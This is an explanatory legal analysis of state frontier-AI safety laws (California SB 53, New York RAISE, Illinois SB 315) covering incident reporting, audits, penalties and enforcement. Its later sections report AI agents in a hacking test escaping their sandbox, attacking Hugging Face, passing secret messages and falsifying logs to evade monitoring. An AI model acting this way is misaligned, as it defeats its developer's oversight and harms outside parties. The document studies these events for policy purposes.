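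The clause on deception leaves the most to interpretation. It gives no baseline for "materially increased" risk. If a model hides a shortcut from its monitoring system to finish a coding task, somebody has to judge whether that makes mass casualties more likely. The clause exempts behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so the exemption probably doesn't apply if a developer tests a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly disables the logs. Even then, the developer must report the event only if it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. These questions have become practical since the model escapes of 2026.

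The reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as how long they run. Suppose that by noon on 4 March Northfield's engineers have enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and an internal review confirms it at noon on 20 March. In Illinois the report is due 72 hours after the engineers have those facts, at noon on 7 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so the deadline is 19 March if the engineers' findings count as discovery and 4 April if discovery means the review's conclusion.

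"Reasonable belief" is the tighter wording because it is an objective test. The reporting period starts when the facts a company knows would persuade a reasonable person, so the company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation. Some early reports will be wrong or incomplete, which is why all three acts allow companies to amend them. None of the acts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, which matters because a junior engineer may have the facts days before a manager does.

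New York's 72-hour reporting period starts from either a formal determination or a reasonable belief. The natural reading is that the earlier event counts, but a company could argue that "or" gives it a choice, which in the example would move the deadline to 23 March. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by using only reasonable belief. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description of the New York rule that mentions only the determination, so a company that relied on it could report too late.

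If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, "as required by law". That last phrase, which all three states use, is unfortunate because it could mean either that the developer should follow any other legal rules about the notice or that it has to give notice only where another law already requires it. The second reading would make the clause almost pointless, so a court would probably prefer the first.

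The public will learn little from these reports. All three acts exempt them from public-records laws, and the agencies publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The secrecy clauses in New York and Illinois also cite the wrong sections. New York's cites section 1421 instead of 1422 for the reports on internal use, and Illinois' cites section 30 instead of 20 for employees' reports. Courts can usually correct such obvious errors, but anyone who wants the documents can use them as an extra argument for disclosure.

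A developer may be able to replace state reporting with a federal equivalent. In California and New York, the agency may designate federal rules that are at least as strict, and compliance with them then counts as compliance with the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, compliance with designated rules counts as compliance with the whole act. The Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one set of federal rules that meets four conditions, including a requirement for audits. If no federal rules meet all four, the agency cannot fulfill this duty.

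### Protection for whistleblowers

California and Illinois forbid every frontier developer, large or small, to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a danger or breach. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and in Illinois also to the state agency. Neither act protects a disclosure to a journalist.

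A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who discovered that the company had secretly cancelled its safety tests would probably not qualify. Both acts leave general whistleblower law in place for other staff.

Large developers must also have a channel for anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. The California act requires the same process in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirement as going beyond California's.

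California's whistleblower protection is stronger than Illinois's because it comes with remedies. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The Illinois act has none of these provisions. It does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a civil penalty, and it rules out private lawsuits under the act. Employees in Illinois therefore seem to depend on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

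### Enforcement and penalties

The attorney general of each state can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, failure to have an audit is also grounds for a penalty. For Northfield, which has $2 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.05% of revenue and a $3 million penalty is 0.15%. The first version of RAISE allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

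The maximum total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the acts do not define. If a company ignores its framework for 100 days while running three models, a court could count one violation, three or 300. Under the New York and Illinois rates, the penalties for 300 violations could in theory total $898 million. But the penalty must reflect the severity of each violation, so a court is unlikely to reach such a sum by multiplication.

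These penalties apply only to large developers. Larkspur, the invented start-up in the lighter tier, must still report critical safety incidents, but if it fails to, the state cannot penalize it under the main penalty clauses and would have to find another law to use. This considerably weakens the lighter tier of duties, and it may surprise readers of summaries that list duties and penalties separately.

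New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, and the agencies can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing. Gluck lists injunctions among the New York attorney general's remedies, but the final penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. None of the three clauses expressly lets a state stop a model's release.

New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Berman and Oberfield see this as an attempt by the governor to soften liability. But the clause does not excuse the developer from reporting, and a defendant could ordinarily make that argument without the clause.

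### Holding companies to their own rules

The most important requirement in the acts is that a large developer "comply with" its own framework. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but the company decides what to promise. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the governor's amendment to RAISE removed an outside standard, the "unreasonable risk" test, which had also applied to a developer's safeguards.

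There is a good case for relying on the companies' own rules. Legislators writing in 2025 could not know which tests would suit the models of 2027, and a test fixed by statute might have stayed in force long after it stopped being useful. Developers know their models best and can revise a framework in weeks. Compliance also costs fairly little for companies that already published frameworks voluntarily. The main change for them is that ignoring their own commitments now carries legal risk. California's legislature found that not every developer's reporting had been consistent and sufficient.

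This weakness exposes a careful company that makes precise promises to more risk than a company that makes vague ones. Suppose Northfield promises not to release any model that helps novices complete more than 20% of the steps in a test on making a pathogen. If it releases a model that scores 30%, the violation is easy to prove. Larkspur, now a large developer, promises only "the safeguards we consider appropriate" in its framework, so it could release the same model and probably break no promise. A cautious lawyer might well advise Northfield to delete the number.

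A week before the release, Northfield could also raise its limit to 40%. It would then have 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, which the acts do not require to be good. The model could be in use before outsiders saw the change, although the model report due by the release date might reveal it.

Publicity offers some protection against this, because a company that weakens its framework has to do so in writing, where journalists, customers and legislators can compare the versions. This protection works only if people read the documents and the company cares about criticism. The ban on misleading statements also discourages promises that the company does not intend to keep. Because the acts add to duties under other law, accident victims may still sue for negligence, and they could try to use the company's violation of its framework as evidence.

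Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rejects SB 53's approach as too weak for catastrophic risks. It argues that safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". This understates the law, because a company must also carry out the intentions it discloses in its framework. The point about verification is stronger, because in California and New York nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it has followed its framework. The Illinois audit is supposed to fill that gap.

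Other critics think the laws require too much. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports warnings that the New York bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy, but these concerned the stricter text of June 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* raises the narrower concern that companies operating nationally will face a patchwork of rules. The final texts make this manageable, because a developer can write one framework in New York's level of detail, put its summaries in the format Illinois requires, and report every incident within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before 2028. Another objection, that the state is forcing companies to speak, concerns constitutional law rather than the burden of compliance.

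A legislature could fix part of the problem without writing its own technical standards. It could require every framework to contain thresholds that an outsider can measure. Companies would still choose their limits, but vagueness would no longer be the safest choice. The legislature could also delay any weakening of a framework until 30 days after the change is published, so that the public learns of it before it takes effect.

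### Attempts to score the drafting

Stanford Law School hosts two systematic attempts to rate SB 53 against the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, a broad set of standards for AI systems, but their results differ widely. In August 2025, the *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* gave the bill 5 out of 5 for safety, transparency and accountability. In the gap analysis of January 2026, which used a four-level scale, the enacted law rated no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles, and only "vague" on safety and accountability.

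The August analysis is the unedited output of Claude Opus 4.1, a language model made by Anthropic. It calculated each score with a formula:

score = 5 × (0.40 × obligations + 0.30 × enforcement + 0.20 × definition + 0.10 × keywords)

"Obligations" measures enforceable provisions that use words such as "shall" and "must". "Enforcement" measures the mechanisms for enforcing them. "Definition" measures how closely the bill matches the principle in meaning, and "keywords" counts matching terms. A bill with full marks for obligations and enforcement and zero for the other two would score 3.5, which rounds up to 4.

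The formula gives more weight to the presence of duties than to their content, because a duty to publish a safety plan and a duty to keep a model from killing people both contain the word "shall". The published results give only the final score for each principle, so readers cannot check the four components. The analysis also treats the deletion of the 10^26 figure from the bill's findings as a move to a more flexible threshold, but findings impose no duties, so deleting a number from them does not change whom the law covers.

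The ratings fell between August and January partly because the bill changed. The August version still had an audit clause, and its removal helps explain the lower rating for accountability. The safety rating fell because the second analysis used a stricter standard for what a safety law should contain. Stanford Law School based that rating on the bill having no ban on deployment, no prescribed method for assessing risk and no real-time monitoring, but the August version does not appear to have had these either.

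Both analyses also mark SB 53 down for omitting subjects it was never meant to cover. The gap analysis rates data stewardship as "absent" because the act has no rules on the origin of training data or on intellectual property. The August analysis recommends additions on accessibility, carbon emissions and retraining for workers. These omissions do not make a law on catastrophic risk unclear or hard to follow, though the subjects may be good ones for legislation.

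Neither method would catch the wrong cross-references in the New York and Illinois acts, or the uncertainty about when California's 15-day period begins. A better test of the drafting would be to give several lawyers the same text and incident, and see how often they agree on whether the company must report it and by when.

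## Independent audits: the hardest clause to draft

Illinois added a yearly audit to provide the outside check that the California and New York laws lack. Legislators in both states had considered an audit requirement and dropped it. An audit clause is hard to draft because it has to define what the auditor examines and who counts as competent and independent. Frontier AI has no established auditing profession whose rules the drafters could have adopted.

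### How the Illinois audit works

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party" to perform an independent audit, but smaller frontier developers need no audit. For a company that becomes a large developer later, the duty begins 90 days after it qualifies. If Larkspur, the invented start-up, first earned more than $500 million in 2028, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

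The enrolled Illinois bill sets no deadline for completing the audit and does not specify the period it must cover. The framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started work that January would find almost no history of compliance to examine. Northfield, the invented software firm, could hire an auditor as late as December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. Requiring an audit report on each calendar year by a fixed date would have removed the uncertainty.

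The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, this requires the firm to have hired such experts in the past, but not to assign one to the audit. It could also exclude a new firm whose founders are excellent engineers but have never employed anyone.

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but may not make the payment or the amount depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". In accounting, the term normally means an investment, such as shares or a loan. Under that definition, the auditor could sell the developer consulting services in the same year. The act also lets a developer use the same auditor indefinitely, and lets an auditor take a job at the developer as soon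 as the audit ends.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. It may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because details of dangerous capabilities could do great harm in the wrong hands. But an auditor without notes would struggle to document the basis for its conclusions, as auditing standards normally require. The clause covers only "materials", so it is also unclear whether an auditor can insist on interviewing staff or testing a model.

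The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations. No clause requires the company to follow the recommendations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The report must disclose who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, their method and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

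Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. If either asks for the report, the company may still redact it. California's SB 1047 would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex. The Illinois drafters exempted unredacted reports from public-records law, so they seem to have expected the state to hold them, but the audit clause gives the state no right to one. The attorney general might still get a full copy through an investigation or lawsuit.

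An auditor who breaks the rules faces no penalty under the act and has no licence that the state could revoke. If Northfield hired an auditor in which it owned shares, the state could penalize Northfield for not having an independent audit. If an auditor signed a false report without the company's knowledge, the state would have to use other law, such as fraud law.

### What the auditor has to check

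An audit could examine whether the company obeyed the statute, whether it kept the promises in its own framework, or whether its models are safe. The Illinois audit covers the company's promises and part of the statute, but not the safety of the models.

The clause limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the act. Section 10 contains the duties to write, publish and follow a framework, to publish model reports, to send summaries of internal-use risks to the state, and to avoid misleading statements. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor need not examine them. If Northfield reported an incident a month late, the auditor could still properly find substantial compliance, unless Northfield's framework had promised timely reports.

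Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers "the Act's obligations", and Cooley (2026), another law firm, also describes an audit of compliance with the whole act. Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini limit it to the framework requirements, which is closer to the text. The act may have added to the confusion, because federal rules can replace it only if they require audits that cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not. The drafters may have believed that it did.

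SB 315 requires neither a test of a model nor a finding that the safeguards work, though some descriptions also suggest that the auditor checks the models. DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as requiring "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", and Cooley lists verifying the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards among the tasks of an AI audit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) defends the law's narrower scope on the grounds that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks.

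The ban on misleading statements could still require the auditor to address questions of safety. Suppose Northfield announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. Because the ban is in section 10, the auditor would have to consider whether that statement was materially false, and would need technical evidence to decide.

A bigger problem is that an audit of a company's promises can only be as demanding as the promises, so a vague framework leaves the auditor little to check. For example, a company that writes "we may also solicit external expert input" keeps its promise whether or not it consults anyone. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites this as wording that nobody can meaningfully audit.

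### The Michigan and California designs

Michigan's bill includes an audit duty that directly addresses vague promises. California has instead passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Michigan HB 4668 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Not law | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Law; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
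| Duty to have an audit | Yes, every year | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What the outside party examines | Compliance with section 10, including the framework | Compliance with the company's safety protocol, the protocol's clarity, and published statements | Risks of an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| State approval of auditors | None | None | Voluntary designation | Compulsory registration |
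| Sanctions on auditors | None in the act | None in the bill | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |

Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require the auditor to report any breach of the company's safety protocol, the bill's equivalent of a framework. The auditor would also have to report any instance where the protocol "was not stated clearly enough" to determine whether the company had complied. The company would still choose its own limits, but the auditor would have to list a vague promise as a defect in a published report.

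Michigan's bill would also give auditors better evidence by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat them. The audit team would need at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in foundation model safety. The attorney general could inspect the unredacted report. However, the bill's independence clause is weaker than Illinois'. It requires the auditor to be "reputable" but doesn't prohibit a financial interest or payment that depends on the result. A committee approved the bill in September 2025, according to LegiPlex, but it has not become law.

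Newsom signed the two California bills on the same day, 9 September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 lets the state designate outside bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to engage one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

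By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating organisations and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The law sets no date for designating the first organisation. Developers have one legal incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

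SB 813's definition of a verification organisation is hard to reconcile with a later clause. A verification organisation must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who audits the controls needed to comply with state law. But the later clause says that an organisation need not conduct compliance audits to register. A group that only tests models therefore seems to fall outside the definition but still be able to register. Some summaries of the law are also out of date. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version with a state AI standards and safety commission. The final law has no commission, but GovBuddy's summary, printed above the law's text, still describes one.

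AB 1405 gives California something Illinois lacks, a way to discipline auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The existing state board investigates auditors who are accountants.

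The legislature loosened one of the bill's independence rules. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the final version bars seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. The scheme may also be expensive to run. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

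The California schemes will arrive late for Illinois, whose first audits can begin on the day California's designation criteria are due, a year before California's registry has to open. Illinois does not require its auditors to have either California status, but a company could more easily defend choosing an auditor that has one.

Virginia's HB 797 / SB 384 also concerns verification organisations. Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois audit duty as the first of its kind in the country, which implies that neither Virginia nor Connecticut had a comparable duty by July 2026. Connecticut's SB 5 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the three main laws, but the provisions Wilson Sonsini describes protect whistleblowers. The law's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and companies must have anonymous reporting channels by 1 January 2027.

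### Standards and the supply of auditors

Three industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, they called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or settled safety standards. The center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task. That is persuasive when the framework sets measurable limits, but an auditor checking a vague one would need an outside standard to decide how much is enough, and no such standard exists.

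The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but this phrase does not settle what makes an audit adequate. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means a specific set of rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as evidence and documentation, but not whether a company has tested a model properly. A court could apply them anyway, or it could look for practices that AI auditors share, though hardly any exist yet. The center suggests that the Illinois agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. This would help honest auditors, but others could ignore it.

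Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, doubt that any existing group is ready to do the audits. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against stated controls, but they have not yet built frontier-model expertise into their methods. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers. The statute forbids financial interests, so an unpaid research partnership may be allowed, although Malackowski and Malackowski think the statute forbids research relationships too.

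They consider the shortage normal and expect a profession to form, as it did in other industries. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built a profession around checking companies' accounts. Both authors co-founded an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain if the prediction comes true.

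The history makes it plausible that demand will produce auditors, but it is weaker support for the Illinois clause as drafted. Underwriters Laboratories tested the products themselves, which SB 315 does not require. According to the paper, the securities laws settled who was qualified to audit, while SB 315 leaves most of that decision to the companies. The paper also argues that a profession forms only after someone has devised a way to measure the technology, but Illinois has required the audits before anyone has agreed on the measurements.

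Cooley offers a more recent comparison, the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits. The Act is a precedent for requiring audits by law, but Cooley gives no evidence on whether such audits change what companies do.

Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so a few competent teams could do all the audits in 2028.

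### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

Auditors find it harder to stay independent in a market with so few clients, because losing one may mean losing much of their business. Illinois forbids tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but a company that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that wants to keep the contract therefore has a reason to call a deviation immaterial.

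Access to the models can create a less obvious dependence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were biased, and an outside group might not have been able to afford the work without the credits. But SB 315 leaves unclear whether credits on that scale would give an auditor a financial interest in the developer.

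SB 813's criteria are more precise. A verification organisation may accept payment at "reasonable market rates", and the agency must consider whether the organisation has any operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. Illinois could go further by having its agency choose the auditors and pay them from the fees that large developers already owe to fund the law's administration. The companies would still pay for the audits, but they could not shop for a lenient auditor. But the agency would need enough expertise to choose well.

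A frank report also creates legal risk for the company, because it could reveal that the company broke its own framework, which is punishable. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. Both precautions are sensible, and a trial audit could lead a company to fix problems early, but the state might never learn of those problems. In the official report, the company may redact trade secrets and security details, but not a finding that is merely embarrassing.

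### Effects on independent researchers

Rules that keep out bad auditors could also discourage researchers who never meant to be auditors. SB 315 does not restrict anyone who studies a model independently. AB 1405 raises more concern because it forbids unregistered people from conducting a covered audit, even if they don't charge for it.

Much depends on what counts as an audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A university team that tests a public chatbot for dangerous answers is not examining internal controls, so it should be free to continue. A non-profit that publishes a judgment on whether a company has followed its SB 53 framework comes closer to conducting a covered audit, because state law requires the company to follow that framework.

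SB 813 also defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts such audits "on behalf of a third party". That probably excludes a group that acts on its own initiative, but it might include one that works for a client or a grant-giving foundation. A group covered by the definition would have to pay an annual fee and follow independence rules designed for commercial audits, or avoid the subject. The agency could remove most of the doubt by using its power under AB 1405 to adopt regulations that exempt unpaid research that relies on public information.

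## What has happened since the laws took effect

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, evidence on compliance has to come from what companies publish, what journalists and watchdog groups notice, and what officials choose to disclose. Almost all of it concerns California's SB 53, because the other two laws have not yet taken effect.

### Published frameworks and reports

Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the duty to publish one began. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by level of risk. These publications are weak evidence that the law changed behaviour because, according to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

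It is harder to tell who else has complied, because California keeps no register of large frontier developers that outsiders could use to check for missing frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The state has also left open how specific a framework must be. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, still list the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law. (One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

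A company can also comply while promising less than before. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This does not show that any of them broke SB 53, because the act lets companies weaken their frameworks openly.

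Even less is known about the confidential summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models. The California Office of Emergency Services' web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports, but gives no count of either. On the default schedule, a large developer should have sent about three summaries by now, but the public cannot tell whether any company has sent one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers also have little guidance on what to put in them. They suggest covering a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards, and who is responsible for decisions about it.

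### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework has special safeguards for that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before the release.

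OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

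If Calvin is right, the sentence in the safety report looks more like a change to the framework than a clarification. OpenAI could lawfully have made that change, but if it was material, the act required a modified framework and a published justification. The act's good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not the duty to comply with the framework.

The facts are also uncertain. OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to establish what the framework meant and perhaps that OpenAI's experts had misjudged the model. Under Michigan's HB 4668, an auditor would have had to report the unclear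 wording as a defect, regardless of who was right about the model.

The office of Attorney General Rob Bonta would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public since. A week after that response, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. The xAI investigation it described concerned non-consensual sexual images made with the company's chatbot, not catastrophic risk.

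The case fits a prediction by ARI, an advocacy group, that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated computing environment. KQED reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in the one internal service that fetched software from outside. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its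 own models.

SB 53 requires a report if an event meets any of the four parts of its definition of a critical safety incident. All four concern frontier models, and OpenAI's most advanced models very likely exceed the compute threshold. The fourth part, on deception, applies only if all three of its elements are present.

| Limb or element | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, causing death or injury | No known injury | No |
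| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Autonomous cyberattack, but no mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| 3. Loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | No |
| 4a. Deception of the developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents falsified parts of their activity logs | Probably |
| 4b. Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The evaluation measured hacking ability | Probably |
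| 4c. Demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk | Attack on a real company, with limited damage | Disputable |

The third part would closely fit the attack if it did not require death or injury. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

The evidence of deception grew stronger over the summer. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found the deception element of the definition arguable, because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation that found agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own logs, according to Mission Local. Falsifying a log is a fairly clear way to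 subvert a developer's monitoring.

The law exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, so KQED overstates the exemption in saying that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exemption arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that testing complex attacks means inviting models to defeat any control they meet, including OpenAI's own. That argument is less convincing for the falsified logs.

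Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities add something to the risk, and that this attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. But about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company without their developer noticing. The attack involved two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. On the facts now public, reporting the incident would have been the safer course, but a company that did not report it would have a respectable defence.

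The state decided that the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. The office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain which element of the deception limb the office thought was missing.

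The dates show a practical problem with the definition. OpenAI knew of the attack by 21 July at the latest, so any report due within 15 days of discovery would have been due by 5 August. The evidence about the logs became public about three weeks later, though OpenAI may have had it earlier. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, when reports are meant to help the government find out about such things. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not solve this, because they depend on the same definition.

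### What OpenAI disclosed, and to whom

On 21 July, OpenAI published its first account of the attack. KQED reports that the company told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which it did not name. Hugging Face had already told the FBI about the attack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in August to share a technical report with "relevant government authorities" and to publish its findings.

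It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent anything to California's Office of Emergency Services. A report under SB 53 could have been very short, because the act requires only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use.

METR and Redwood learned more, but OpenAI set limits on their investigation. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. The state had no part in setting these limits because SB 53 does not require an outside investigation.

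Other states relied on general laws. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve documents and stop its tests of advanced hacking. None of the 15 states has a frontier-AI law, and the letter cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes instead. Alabama then opened its own investigation. The statutes cited in the letter do not have SB 53's casualty threshold, but it is unclear how well consumer law applies to an internal test that went wrong.

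Bonta has also announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. SB 53 could be relevant to that investigation even if the attack was not reportable. OpenAI would have violated the law if its framework promised controls on internal use that the company did not apply during the test, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Responses and proposed amendments

The sponsors of the three state laws responded together on 3 September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Under this agreement, which third parties could verify, companies would slow down until progress on safety had overtaken the race to build more capable systems. The sponsors said that the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was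 likely to advance faster than governments could act.

The statement proposes no amendments to the sponsors' own laws, none of which requires a company to join such an agreement. A developer could make its promise binding in California by writing it into its safety framework, but the promise would bind only until the developer revised the framework. The statement also does not address whether competition law would allow rivals to agree to slow down.

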